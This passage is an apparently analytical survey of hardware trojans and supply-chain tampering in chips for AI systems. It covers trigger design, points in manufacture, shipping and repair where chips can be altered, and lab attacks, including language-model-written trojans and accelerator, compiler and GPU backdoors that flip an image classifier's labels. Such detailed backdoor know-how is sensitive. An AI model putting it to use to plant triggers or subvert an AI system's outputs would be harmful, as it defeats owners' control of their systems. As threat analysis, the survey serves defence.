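# Hardware Trojans and Tampering in the Chip Supply and Maintenance Chain

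## How chips are made, delivered and serviced, and where they can be altered

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuitry that makes the chip misbehave under conditions the attacker chose. The attacker is usually someone with legitimate access to the design, such as an engineer at the chip company, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, or a worker at the factory. After the chip leaves the factory, other people who handle it can add a component to the circuit board, rewrite the firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware), or swap a genuine part for a fake.

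The problem exists because almost no company makes a chip alone any more. Most chip companies own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for others. This is especially true of the most advanced chips, which include those that run large AI models, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST. Some researchers therefore assume that any company in the chain could be compromised. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on hiding parts of a design from outsiders, calls this a zero-trust model. The assumption is used for planning and is not evidence of how often anyone cheats.

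### Trigger and payload

Most trojans have two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, and the payload is what the trojan then does.

A chip's logic consists of wires that carry a 0 or a 1 and gates that combine them. Jain, Zhou and Guin (2021), in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*, give about the simplest trojan possible. The attacker adds an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, and connects its inputs to several wires already in the chip. That is the trigger. The attacker then breaks into one useful wire and inserts an OR gate, which outputs 1 when either of its inputs is 1, and feeds the trigger into it. While the trigger is 0, the OR gate passes the original value through and the chip works. When the trigger becomes 1, the wire reads 1 whatever it ought to read. A variant in *An Automated Framework for Generating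 Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) flips the value instead. With two trigger wires T1 and T2 and a victim wire P, the new value is

P′ = P ⊕ (T1 · T2)

where the dot is AND and ⊕ is "exclusive or", so P changes only when T1 and T2 are both 1.

The attacker picks trigger wires that are almost never 1. Suppose there are eight, and each is 1 in one clock cycle out of a thousand, independently of the rest. All eight would then be 1 at the same time by chance once in 10²⁴ cycles, which would take a chip running a billion cycles a second roughly 30 million years. Real wires are correlated, so the actual odds will differ, but ordinary testing is unlikely to activate a well-chosen trigger by chance. Someone who knows which input sets all eight wires to 1 can activate it at will.

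A trigger can also be a counter. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans*, a 2023 survey of defenses, shows a "time bomb" that goes off when a k-bit counter reaches 2ᵏ − 1. At a billion counts a second, a 32-bit counter fills in about four seconds and a 58-bit counter in about nine years. But an ordinary counter loses its value when the power is cut, so a time bomb meant for the distant future has to keep its count in permanent storage or read the date from somewhere. Jain and colleagues describe a version that counts only occurrences of a rare condition, which makes it even harder for a tester to reach the end of the count.

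### Four effects on an AI system

*TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating trojans in design code, sorts them by result: changed function, leaked information, denial of service, and degraded performance. For an AI server, it is more useful to sort them by their effect on the whole system, which gives a slightly different set of four categories.

*Stopping* means that the system halts or will not start. Its owner notices at once but may not learn why. *Leaking* means that secrets get out, such as encryption keys or model weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves), while the system's behavior stays the same. *Degrading* makes the system slower or more error-prone, without steering its errors toward a particular result. *Redirecting* changes the system's decisions to ones the attacker wants, while it otherwise appears to work normally.

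Redirecting is much harder for an attacker than the other three. An attacker can use the OR gate above to ruin a calculation without knowing its purpose. To change a particular verdict from guilty to innocent, the attacker must make the fault alter the right numbers at the right moment and leave everything else alone. The 2023 survey of defenses lists leaking and denial of service as the most common payloads. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists model corruption and the planting of backdoors among the possible effects of a trojan in an AI chip, but it cites an earlier review for this and reports no test of its own.

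### Trojans, implants, firmware, backdoors and counterfeits

Rekhi and colleagues use "hardware trojan" for hidden changes to silicon, circuit boards and firmware. Reserving the term for silicon is clearer, because tampering with boards or firmware requires different people and leaves different evidence.

An implant is an extra component added to a finished board or device. An assembler, a courier's employee or a repair technician can fit one, and an inspector who has a reference board can in principle see it. Altered firmware does not change how the board looks, and an attacker may be able to install it over a network. The owner can often remove it by writing a clean copy, unless the altered version interferes with the rewriting.

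A backdoor built in by the maker is harder to identify because it is part of the genuine design. Every unit contains it and matches the reference, so comparing units won't reveal it. The maker may even document it as a feature for debugging or remote support, in which case the dispute is over what the maker intended.

People counterfeit chips mostly to make money. A counterfeit may be a used chip with a new label, a cheap copy, or a surplus unit that the factory made and sold without authorization. It need not contain a hidden function, but a seller who can get a fake past a buyer's checks could, with more skill and a different motive, get a tampered part past them too.

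### One server, from specification to scrap

Take a server built around accelerators, the chips that run AI models quickly, from NVIDIA.

A chip begins as a specification. Architects, planners, finance staff and large customers decide what the chip is for and which protections it will have. Any of them can argue for leaving out a protection or keeping a test port open in the finished product. Colleagues will see the decision, but it will look like an ordinary design choice.

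Engineers then write the design as code, but they buy some blocks from other firms, for instance to handle memory or networking. They build everything from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of basic logic gates. A block vendor can hide a trojan in its product, and the buyer's engineers may have little chance of finding it because vendors often deliver blocks in a form that hides their inner workings. According to the 2023 survey, inserting a trojan early takes the attacker fewer resources and affects more chips, since a trojan in a popular block ends up in every chip that uses the block.

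Design software turns the code into gates and the gates into a layout. In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) asked what an attacker could do by compromising only that software, or one of the open-source libraries inside it. A corrupted synthesis tool could add logic while translating the design, and a corrupted checking tool could then fail to report that the resulting gates differ from the engineers' code. By combining known software attacks with the steps of chip design, they arrived at 717 possible attacks and rated 60 of them highly feasible. The 717 are combinations in a classification scheme, and nobody has seen most of them tried, but Hashmat and colleagues carried out three on a set of open-source design tools. The design company's own engineers are best placed to notice such an attack, if they repeat the checks with tools from a different source.

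The finished layout goes to the foundry. NVIDIA, in its annual filing for fiscal year 2026, names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as foundries it uses. Foundry staff can add gates in unused space, or alter materials and dimensions so that a circuit ages badly. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, a 2026 paper, describes an attack of the second kind, in which a foundry or block vendor tampers with the unit that does an accelerator's multiplying and adding so that it wears out early and starts to make errors. The chip company finds nothing wrong when it tests the unit new. This attack counts as degrading in the terms above, with wear taking the place of a trigger.

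Researchers disagree about whether the designer or the foundry poses the greater threat. Rekhi and colleagues rate trojan threats on a scale from 0 to 10. A conspiracy of designer, integrator (whoever combines the blocks) and manufacturer scores 10, one without the manufacturer scores 8, and one without the designer scores 6. These scores are judgments rather than measurements, and are meant only to rank the threats. The reasoning is that a designer knows which inputs are rare enough for a good trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), however, treats trojans from the factory as much harder to detect, because careful analysis of the design files can expose the designer's. These views can both be right. A designer can hide a trojan better, but colleagues can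 reread the file that contains it. A trojan added at the factory exists only in silicon, so finding it requires examining the chip itself.

The 2022 paper adds that a foundry might alter only some chips in a batch, so a buyer who inspects a sample could miss them. If five chips in a hundred are altered and the buyer takes five apart at random, the buyer has about a 23% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

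The next step is packaging, which combines several pieces of silicon in one housing to make an accelerator. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the main parts are logic dies from TSMC and stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them, joined by a packaging process called CoWoS. The memory comes from other companies (for NVIDIA, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung), so a packaging plant handles parts from several firms. Its staff could substitute a die or tamper with a connection, and once they seal the package, a buyer needs X-rays or destructive inspection to detect either change.

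### Testing, and what a tester compares with

Rekhi and colleagues call testing security-critical because it is the last good chance to catch a trojan before the chip is in use. Production tests are designed to find natural faults such as broken wires, and a chip with a trojan can pass all of them. Jain and colleagues add that the foundry often runs the tests itself. An attacker there knows the test patterns and can choose a trigger that none of them will set off.

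A tester who suspects tampering can compare chips with a golden chip, one known to be unaltered. The surest way to find one is to take sample chips apart layer by layer and check them against the design. This destroys the samples, so the tester can only infer that the other chips made with them are unaltered too. If the trojan was in the design from the start, every chip has it and no golden chip exists.

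Comparing chips without destroying them usually relies on side channels, which are physical traces of a chip's activity such as power use, timing or radio emission. A trojan's extra gates draw a little more current, but current also varies slightly between any two unaltered chips, and that variation can mask a tiny trojan.

Around this time someone also loads secret keys onto the chip, a step that Rekhi and colleagues call provisioning. The keys are used for attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its identity and the software it has loaded, and another computer checks the signature. Attestation is a good way to find altered firmware, but it does much less against a trojan, because the report covers software and the trojan is in the circuit. Anyone who copied the keys during provisioning could sign a false report.

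### Boards, shipping and resale

NVIDIA's filing lists Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. For its Vera Rubin systems, NVIDIA also names Pegatron, Quanta and Inventec among its manufacturing and systems partners in Taiwan. Workers at these companies mount the chips on boards along with power circuits, network parts and the memory that holds firmware. A worker could add an implant or load altered firmware. Routine camera inspection may catch an unexpected component, unless the attacker has also changed the reference image or the board's drawings.

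Attackers can intercept equipment in transit and alter it before the buyer receives it, which is called interdiction. Freight handlers, customs officers and warehouse staff all have access to the boxes along the way, and the law sometimes adds another stop. In February 2026, according to NVIDIA's filing, the US government licensed small shipments of its H200 accelerators to certain customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. The filing describes an export control and no tampering, but a buyer in China cannot watch the inspection. Seals and serial numbers help buyers detect tampering only if the attacker cannot reproduce them.

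Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a trojan into a chip once it is packaged. *Ten years of hardware Trojans* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless includes distribution among its seven attack scenarios. These claims are compatible because someone who cannot change a chip can still swap it for another. Resale offers the most opportunities for this. Brokers buy surplus and used equipment whose history they may not know, and discarded chips often end up in new hardware. Xue and colleagues also include attacks on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuitry the owner configures after purchase. Anyone who can load a new configuration onto these chips can add a trojan, even after they leave the factory.

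### Installation, updates and repair

At the data center, technicians put the server in a rack and connect its management controller, a small separate computer on the server board. Administrators can use it to restart the machine, read its sensors and install firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. Someone with the right password, or a flaw to exploit, can also use it to gain access below the operating system without touching the server.

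Servers receive firmware updates for years. The maker signs each update, and the server checks the signature before installing it. This blocks updates from outsiders, but it doesn't prevent tampering by the maker or by someone who has stolen the maker's signing key. Few owners can examine an update closely enough to know what it changes. Smith and Ingram count insecure update mechanisms among the main weaknesses of AI systems in operation.

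When a part fails, a repair technician has a plausible reason to open the machine and bring in components. The technician can swap a memory module, rewrite a firmware chip, or fit an interposer, a small circuit that sits between two components and reads or alters the signals passing between them. Smith and Ingram cite an attack in which researchers with physical access to a server's graphics processor extracted a complete AI model by reading the unencrypted traffic on its connection. A colleague watching the repair may notice a strange part, but if the new part looks exactly like the old one, the repair will look normal.

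State policy can also affect service access. NVIDIA warns in its filing that export licenses may impose conditions on the installation, maintenance and use of its products, so a machine's owner does not always decide alone who maintains it.

### The AI enforcer and its spare parts

An AI enforcer is a hypothetical AI system, or a set of copies, that would apply a regime's founding rules for decades or longer. The idea is interesting because software, unlike a human official, could arguably hold the same goals indefinitely. Its operators can copy the model weights exactly, store them in several places and check that they have not changed, but they cannot do the same with the machines it runs on.

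Chips, memory, fans and power supplies wear out. If the average part lasts six years, an enforcer that runs for sixty needs about ten complete sets of hardware, and all the parties described above handle each set. The tenth set will also differ from the first, because makers introduce new designs and eventually stop selling old chips. NVIDIA, for example, launched its Blackwell design in 2024 and in early 2026 expected to ship the next one, Rubin, within the following fiscal year. A golden chip saved from the founding year can't be used to check a design that appeared thirty years later, and someone has to adapt the enforcer's software to run on the new design.

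A regime could stockpile spares. Until they ran out, it would be exposed only to the people who made them and those who guard them. If it built its own foundry, it would depend on the foundry's staff and equipment suppliers. Either way, someone outside the enforcer provides the next part and could at least withhold it. Whether they could also use the part to change the enforcer's decisions is a much harder technical question.

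## Laboratory demonstrations of trojans in chip designs and layouts

Researchers began publishing working designs for hardware trojans around 2008. They had no trojans from real attacks to study, so they built their own to find out how small a trojan could be and how much it could do. Most of the researchers tried to take over an ordinary processor or leak an encryption key. None of the trojans described below changes what an AI model decides, but several would give an attacker control of the computer that runs one.

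### A processor with a hidden way in

Before 2008, the best worked example was a 406-gate circuit from IBM researchers that, in simulation, could leak the key from an encryption chip but do nothing else. In 2008, King, Tucek and colleagues, in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, tried to build circuitry that would let an attacker run any attack later, rather than building in a particular one. They edited the source code of the Leon3, an open-source processor, in two ways and called the results Illinois Malicious Processors.

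One version adds a small circuit that checks the bytes passing through the processor for a preset sequence. When the sequence appears, the processor stops enforcing memory protection, which normally keeps ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. A program with no special rights can then find its own entry in the operating system's records and give itself administrator rights. The circuit added 959 gates to a processor of about 1.79 million, an increase of 0.05%. The attacker must first get a program running on the machine.

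The other version, with 1,341 extra gates, doesn't require even that. It adds a "shadow mode", in which the processor runs the attacker's instructions from a reserved part of its cache (fast memory on the chip), hidden from the operating system and the other chips on the board. The attacker sends the machine an unrequested network packet. The operating system inspects the packet and discards it, but inspecting it passes the contents through the processor, where the trojan loads them as code. In the demonstration, that code changed the result of the password check so that one password chosen by the attacker opened any account.

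King and colleagues ran both of these attacks on a configurable chip with a full Linux system, at 40 MHz. They tested a third, which steals users' passwords, only in a simulator, and they did not fabricate a chip. They also measured how much the machine slowed down, to judge whether an operator might notice. Other programs ran 1.32% slower on average when an intruder logged in with the real password and copied a file, and 1.34% slower when the intruder did the same through the trojan. Leaving shadow mode on all the time slowed them by 13.0%, which is much easier to notice.

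King and colleagues' design makes redirecting a system look less difficult than the OR-gate trojan did. The attacker builds only the access into the chip and writes the rest of the attack once the target's software exists. However, the later attack is software, and some of it may leave traces that the machine's owner can find.

### How long a trigger stays hidden

King and colleagues point out that the byte sequence can be as long as the attacker likes, which reduces accidental activation. Suppose a trigger needs one exact value of n bits, and the chip receives r random values per second. The average time until the trigger goes off by chance is

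2ⁿ / r seconds.

At a billion random values per second, the results are:

| Bits that must match | Average time to a chance match |
|---|---|
| 16 | 66 microseconds |
| 32 | 4.3 seconds |
| 48 | 3.3 days |
| 64 | 585 years |
| 128 | about 10²² years |

If a single 64-bit value triggers a trojan, a tester has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, possible values to try. At a billion random values per second, the average wait to set off the trojan is 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 585 years. Testing one chip this way for a full day would give roughly one chance in 210,000 of setting it off. Trying the values in order, without repeats, only halves the average wait.

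A 64-bit trigger could still go off by accident if the trojan were in enough chips. If a million chips each received a billion random values per second, one of them would trigger about every five hours. An attacker who wants the trojan to stay dormant across a large fleet for decades would choose a longer value. The attacker also has to know something about the data that the chip will process, because real inputs aren't random, and a trigger that matched a common pattern, such as 64 zeros, might go off on the first day.

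### Trojans for someone who holds only the layout

King and colleagues assumed their attacker had the processor's source code. A foundry usually receives only the layout, which describes the shapes to print on silicon. Adding a thousand gates at that stage means finding empty space for them and connecting them through wiring that is already dense. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) thought this could be impractical and that an inspector with a microscope would find the new gates, so they looked for a trojan that adds no gates or wiring.

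In 2013, Becker and colleagues first presented a method that changes a chip's dopants, the traces of other elements that a foundry adds to silicon so that a region conducts with either negative or positive charges. By switching the type of dopant in parts of a few transistors, they could fix a gate's output at 1 or 0, whatever its inputs. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay as the designer drew them.

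"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" describes a trojan in a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs can use to make encryption keys. The generator encrypts an internal state to produce each 128-bit number. The trojan fixes all but n bits of that state at values the attacker knows. The output still looks random because good encryption turns even small differences in the state into very different numbers. With n set to 32, the output passed NIST's standard statistical tests for randomness. Someone unaware of the trojan would have to search 2¹²⁸ possible numbers, but the attacker has to try only 2³², which takes about four seconds at a billion guesses per second.

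The generator also tests itself at each power-up by comparing a 32-bit checksum of its output with a stored value. Since a wrong output has one chance in 2³² of producing the right checksum, the attacker can simulate a few billion sets of frozen values and use one that passes. The self-test still catches manufacturing faults, so it raises no suspicion.

In another experiment, Becker and colleagues altered two gates in an encryption circuit so that they drew extra current for one combination of data. Every output remained correct, but someone who measured the power use and knew what to look for could work out the key. This is a side-channel trojan, and like the altered generator it needs no trigger. Both count as leaking trojans. Becker and colleagues demonstrated them on simulated 45-nanometer layouts, with no measurement noise in the power traces, and nobody fabricated the altered circuits.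 They argue that a foundry could do so because companies already use a similar dopant technique to protect chips from copying. The trojans were less invisible than they had hoped. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, could tell the dopant types apart with an electron microscope, though they needed up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer requires.

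Those trojans are small partly because they are always on. An always-on trojan can leak data quietly, but it is poorly suited to taking over a processor, because any change that lets every program do anything is likely to show up in testing. A digital trigger avoids this by keeping the trojan dormant until it is needed, but the trigger takes up space on the chip. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) presents a trojan that is both tiny and dormant because its trigger doesn't use digital logic.

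The trigger is a capacitor, which stores electric charge. Each time a nearby wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge moves into the capacitor, then gradually leaks away. If the wire switches often enough in a short period, the capacitor fills and the circuit forces one stored bit to the value the attacker wants, for example the bit that records whether the current program has full privileges. The capacitor and a few transistors fit in the space of a single gate and serve the same purpose as a counter made from hundreds of gates.

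This trigger responds to how fast a wire switches rather than to a particular value, so the 64-bit arithmetic doesn't apply. To keep it hidden, the attacker has to find a wire that ordinary software rarely switches but that a specially written program can switch rapidly. A digital simulation of the chip won't help the defender much, because it tracks ones and zeros and doesn't model the stored charge.

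Yang and colleagues went further than King or Becker by having their chip made. Their trojan worked in a complete open-source processor, the OR1200, in 65-nanometer silicon. A fabricated chip is much better evidence of what someone at a foundry could physically do than a simulation is.

A foundry may also be able to insert a trojan made of ordinary gates, despite Becker's doubts. In *Side-Channel Trojan Insertion* (2021), Perez, Imran, Vaz and Pagliarini took the role of a foundry and added a side-channel trojan through an engineering change order, which chip designers use to fix late mistakes. Layout software adds or replaces a few cells in a nearly finished design, reconnects the wires around them and leaves everything else in place. The same software helps an attacker find space and route wires, the two obstacles Becker and colleagues had named. Perez and Pagliarini followed this in 2023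 with a demonstration in silicon.

### Trojans inside standard cells

Several papers from 2026 describe trojans placed in the standard cells that engineers use to build most of a chip. The simplest of these attacks replaces one genuine cell with another.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, examined electron-microscope images of four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometer processes. Seen from the back of the chip, a cell appears mainly as a pattern of bright dots, which are vertical connections to the wiring. They compared the dot patterns of cells that have the same width but different functions. In all of the four chips' cell libraries, they found pairs with identical or nearly identical patterns, and in most of these pairs one cell computes the opposite of the other. The 28-nanometer library had five exact matches, the 90 and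 40-nanometer libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometer library had only near matches.

Dorschel and colleagues then designed a trojan for the Ibex, a small open-source processor core. Swapping three cells in a 65-nanometer version, or two in a 28-nanometer version, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. The attack adds no gates, whereas King and colleagues had added 959, and it needs no new wires because the connections of the swapped cells line up. But the trojan has no trigger, so any program that tries a forbidden operation will succeed, and a routine test of the protection could expose that. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that a version with a trigger would take significantly more swaps. They completed the layouts and checked them in timing simulations, but did not manufacture them.

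To defend against this exact attack, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five matching pairs, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but the design would no longer include a legitimate cell that it could be mistaken for. The researchers expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from a single 28-nanometer library, and the best AI accelerators use processes several generations newer.

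A more ambitious attack hides a complete trojan, including its trigger, inside a cell. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, the attacker supplies the cell library, and some of its cells contain a hidden circuit that activates after a chosen sequence of rare events. The netlist, the engineers' list of cells and connections, looks the same as it would with unmodified cells. The attacker makes the trigger rare by requiring events in sequence rather than on several wires at once. At a billion cycles per second, six independent once-in-a-thousand events in a row would happen by chance about once in 32 years.

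The four test designs ranged from a serial port with 1,990 gates to an encryption core with 160,756. Infecting 10 cells in the encryption core increased its area by 0.03%, while infecting 20 in the serial port increased its area by 3.63%. All of these results came from simulations with a 45-nanometer library. Detection tools found nothing, but the structural tools were almost guaranteed to fail because they examine the netlist, which the attack does not change.

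The attack's timing is also inconsistent, because the software picks cells to infect by analyzing the finished netlist, but the attacker is supposed to tamper with the library before the netlist exists. A library vendor who altered a common cell without seeing the design would infect every copy of it, with little idea what would set the trojans off. *LIB-TRAP* (Dharavath, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) handles this better by splitting the attack into two steps. The foundry first gives its customer a library in which one cell, a simple buffer that passes its input along, has room for a trojan whose extra input is disabled. The customer designs the chip with this cell and sees nothing odd, because the foundry also supplied the figures for the cell's size, speed and power use. When the layout comes back for fabrication, the foundry replaces chosen copies with active ones and connects their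 extra input to a neighboring wire. A signal on that wire forces the buffer's output to 1.

Dharavath and colleagues simulated this with 32- and 130-nanometer libraries on three designs. In the 32-nanometer encryption core, the tampered library raised the cell count from 14,681 to 14,683 and the area by about 0.004%, and activating one buffer changed neither figure. They report that machine-learning classifiers identified infected designs with only 24% to 40% accuracy. I would not read that as proof of stealth, because reversing the answers of a yes-or-no classifier that is right 24% of the time makes it right 76% of the time.

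### Trojans written by a language model

The trojans described so far took specialists some effort to design. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write trojans. Researchers had already automated parts of this work, and a tool called GHOST (2024) had used language models, but it gave them only the text of the design. CITADEL also supplies a map of how data flows through the chip. GPT-5 ranks entries from a public catalog of hardware weaknesses by how well they fit the design, a person chooses a weakness and a signal to attack, and the model rewrites the relevant block of code.

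GPT-5 produced 15 trojans across five designs, including an encryption core, a small processor and a memory controller. All 15 compiled, could be translated into gates, and worked when the researchers supplied the trigger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 did worse on the same prompts, often writing unstable logic or triggers that went off too easily. Some models' safety rules blocked the work. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these results probably understate what an attacker could get today.

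The triggers were less impressive than the success rate suggests. CITADEL specifies a trigger condition rarer than one in 10,000. In the published example, the trojan makes an encryption core reuse an old block of data when 16 bits match and the core is idle. Random data will match 16 bits about once in 65,536 tries. If every test block started from an idle core, the largest test, which used 100,000 random blocks, would have about a 78% chance of setting off the trojan at least once. A 64-bit trigger would have been far harder to hit. Thangellamudi and colleagues could presumably have specified one, so the weakness is more in the specification than in the model.

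It is unclear how much automated code writing helps a real attacker. King and colleagues needed only 68 and 117 lines of new code for their two mechanisms. An engineer with permission to edit a processor's source could write that much unaided. A language model would be more useful to someone who has the access but lacks the skill, or who has to understand an unfamiliar design quickly.

### What the attackers were given

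The researchers all granted their imagined attackers some access and some knowledge of the design, and these assumptions differ a good deal:

| Demonstration | Access | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Edit the processor's source code | How the processor handles memory and caches |
| Becker and colleagues | Change the dopant masks | Which transistors hold the generator's state, or where the encryption circuit can leak |
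| Yang and colleagues | Add a gate to a finished layout | Which wire to tap and which bit to force |
| Perez and Pagliarini | Edit a finished layout at the foundry | Which part of the circuit handles the secret |
| Dorschel and colleagues | Swap cells in the layout file | Which cells decide a program's privileges |
| *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* | Alter the cell library | The netlist, to choose cells with rare inputs |
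| Dharavath and colleagues | Supply the library and fabricate the chip | The netlist, recovered from the layout |
| Thangellamudi and colleagues | Edit source code while integrating blocks | The source code and its data flow |

The access these attacks require is often realistic. Dorschel and colleagues argue that one person who can change the layout file is enough for their attack, because everyone downstream will process the altered file as usual. That person could be a foundry employee or an outsider who breaks into the system customers use to submit designs. The attack by Dharavath and colleagues requires more access, because the foundry has to tamper with the library and then return to the same customer's chip during fabrication.

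I think the demonstrations assume the attacker knows too much about the design. The Leon3, the OR1200 and the Ibex are all open source, so the researchers could read what each part does before they changed the layout. A foundry employee who opens the file for a commercial accelerator sees billions of shapes, without the engineers' code or comments. The employee has to reconstruct the netlist and then find the handful of cells that matter. Software for the reconstruction exists, and Dharavath and colleagues rely on it, but they tested their attack on designs of at most about 63,000 cells. CITADEL doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from readable source code. An accomplice at the design company could solve it by telling the employee which cell to change, in a single message, which is a good reason to worry about collusion.

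Even after finding the right cell, the employee has to make a change that meets the chip's timing limits and the foundry's rules for what it can print. The employee also has to make it before the foundry produces the masks, the stencils for the chip's layers. Access logs may record the edit, and a comparison with the customer's original file would expose it. The finished chips then go through production tests and perhaps inspection of a few samples. An employee who only wants the chip to fail early can skip much of the search for the right cell.

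The maker of a trojan with a trigger also has to get the right input to the finished chip, a problem that the laboratory experiments mostly avoid. King and colleagues could send a packet to their own test machine, and Yang and colleagues could run a program on their own chip. A foundry employee may not know which building the chip will end up in, and may have to deliver the input years later and through a network that the owner has closed to outsiders.

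## Experiments that change an AI model's behavior through its hardware

An AI model needs outside data to be useful, and an attacker who has tampered with its chip can hide a trigger in that data. A sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a document can carry the trigger into a machine that no outsider can reach over a network. Making the trigger produce a particular wrong answer is harder, because designers usually finish an accelerator before the model exists, and whoever builds in a trojan doesn't yet know which numbers to change.

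### A trojan programmed after delivery

Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, got around this by putting an empty trojan in the accelerator and loading its instructions later. They used a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running on a configurable chip, and a VGG-16 image classifier they had trained to recognize German road signs.

The accelerator can't hold the whole model, so it loads the weights from memory a piece at a time. The trojan is in the circuit that does the loading. It compares the memory address of each incoming piece with a short list, and when an address matches, it replaces certain weights with its own. The accelerator then computes with the altered weights. The copy in memory doesn't change, so a checksum of the stored model won't detect the tampering.

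The attacker needs access twice, first to insert the trojan during design or manufacture, and later to copy the model on the finished device, work out the replacement weights and load them. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that the second step could happen in a repair shop or through a remote update. Different people can carry out the two steps without knowing the details of each other's work, so a technician could complete an attack that a chip designer had prepared years earlier.

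In the test, a patch covering 6.25% of the picture made the system classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. This worked 78.15% of the time with 30 weights replaced, and replacing more raised the rate only to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as for the untampered model in the 8-bit format that the accelerator uses. The accelerator's circuitry grew by 0.24% and ran no slower. Warnecke and colleagues say the 30 weights are 0.069% of the model's parameters, but that percentage fits only the final layer, which has about 44,000 parameters, and the 30 weights are a far smaller share of the whole network.

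Warnecke and colleagues loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring the chip, but an ordinary accelerator can't be reconfigured after manufacture. It would need a hidden way to receive the weights, which the owner might find. The owner could also run the same pictures through a software copy of the model on other hardware and compare the labels, but this exposes the trojan only if one of the pictures contains the patch.

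### Splitting the attack between model and chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs much less circuitry than a trojan that stores weights, because the model itself detects the trigger. The attack alters one to three neurons in an image classifier so that they produce unusually large values when a three-by-three-pixel square appears in the picture. On untampered hardware, the model still labels the picture correctly. On the tampered accelerator, a small circuit reads a few bits of those neurons' outputs and, if they pass a threshold, adds a large number to the score of the label that the attacker wants.

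Amgain and colleagues tested this on four standard image collections, from handwritten digits to the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. With the trojan, 93% to 100% of the marked pictures got the attacker's label, compared with at most 0.6% without it. Accuracy on unmarked pictures fell by less than three percentage points. Two backdoor-detection tools flagged none of the altered models, as expected, since nothing in the model connects the square to a wrong label.

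The attacker here is the company that builds the accelerator and installs the model on it. An owner who trained the model could find the edit by comparing the installed weights with the original, but only if the device lets anyone read the weights back, which Amgain and colleagues consider impractical. An owner who downloaded an already altered model has no clean copy to compare. The attack targets specialized chips in small devices, and Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs. Their figures for the trojan's size and power use are estimates from chip-design software.

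### A compiler that adds the trojan

An attacker can also corrupt the software that turns a model into a circuit, without changing the model's weights. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) did this with FINN, an open-source tool that generates a dedicated accelerator for a particular network. The altered version of FINN adds a trojan to the last layer, which produces one score for each possible label. A counter triggers the trojan on the fifth picture. The trojan then either acts once and restarts the count, or stays on permanently. It can raise or lower one label's score, or swap the scores of two labels.

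Ahmed and colleagues ran the results on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board, with one network that reads digits and another that sorts pictures of objects into ten categories:

| Payload | When it acts | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trojan | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise one label's score | Every fifth picture | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise one label's score | From the fifth picture on | 10.12% | 10.00% |
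| Swap two labels' scores | Every fifth picture | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two labels' scores | From the fifth picture on | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower one label's score | Every fifth picture | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Lower one label's score | From the fifth picture on | 84.33% | 78.84% |

FINN's own check detected none of this because it tests a single input and then resets the circuit, so the counter never reaches five. Testing a handful of pictures in a row would have exposed these versions, but an attacker could just as easily set the counter to five million.

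The permanent swap matters most for an AI enforcer. It exchanges two of the ten categories and leaves the other eight correct. If a system had one output for "guilty" and another for "innocent", the same circuit could exchange them without any information about the case. A language model normally scores possible next words instead, and the meaning of a word depends on the sentence around it. But if engineers added a final stage with a fixed set of verdicts, perhaps to make the rulings easier to process, they would give an attacker a much simpler target.

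### The same model on a new GPU

Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, used ordinary NVIDIA GPUs and tampered only with the model. Their attack relies on rounding differences between GPUs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies between GPUs. In one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an A100 gave about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 about 0.99999905.

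Such differences almost never change a model's answer. To make one do so, Möller and colleagues picked a picture and adjusted the model's weights until its two leading labels for that picture were almost tied. They then made 256 variants of the model by reordering weights or flipping a few bits, and ran them on both GPUs to find one that gave a different label on each. If none did, they repeated the process, up to six times.

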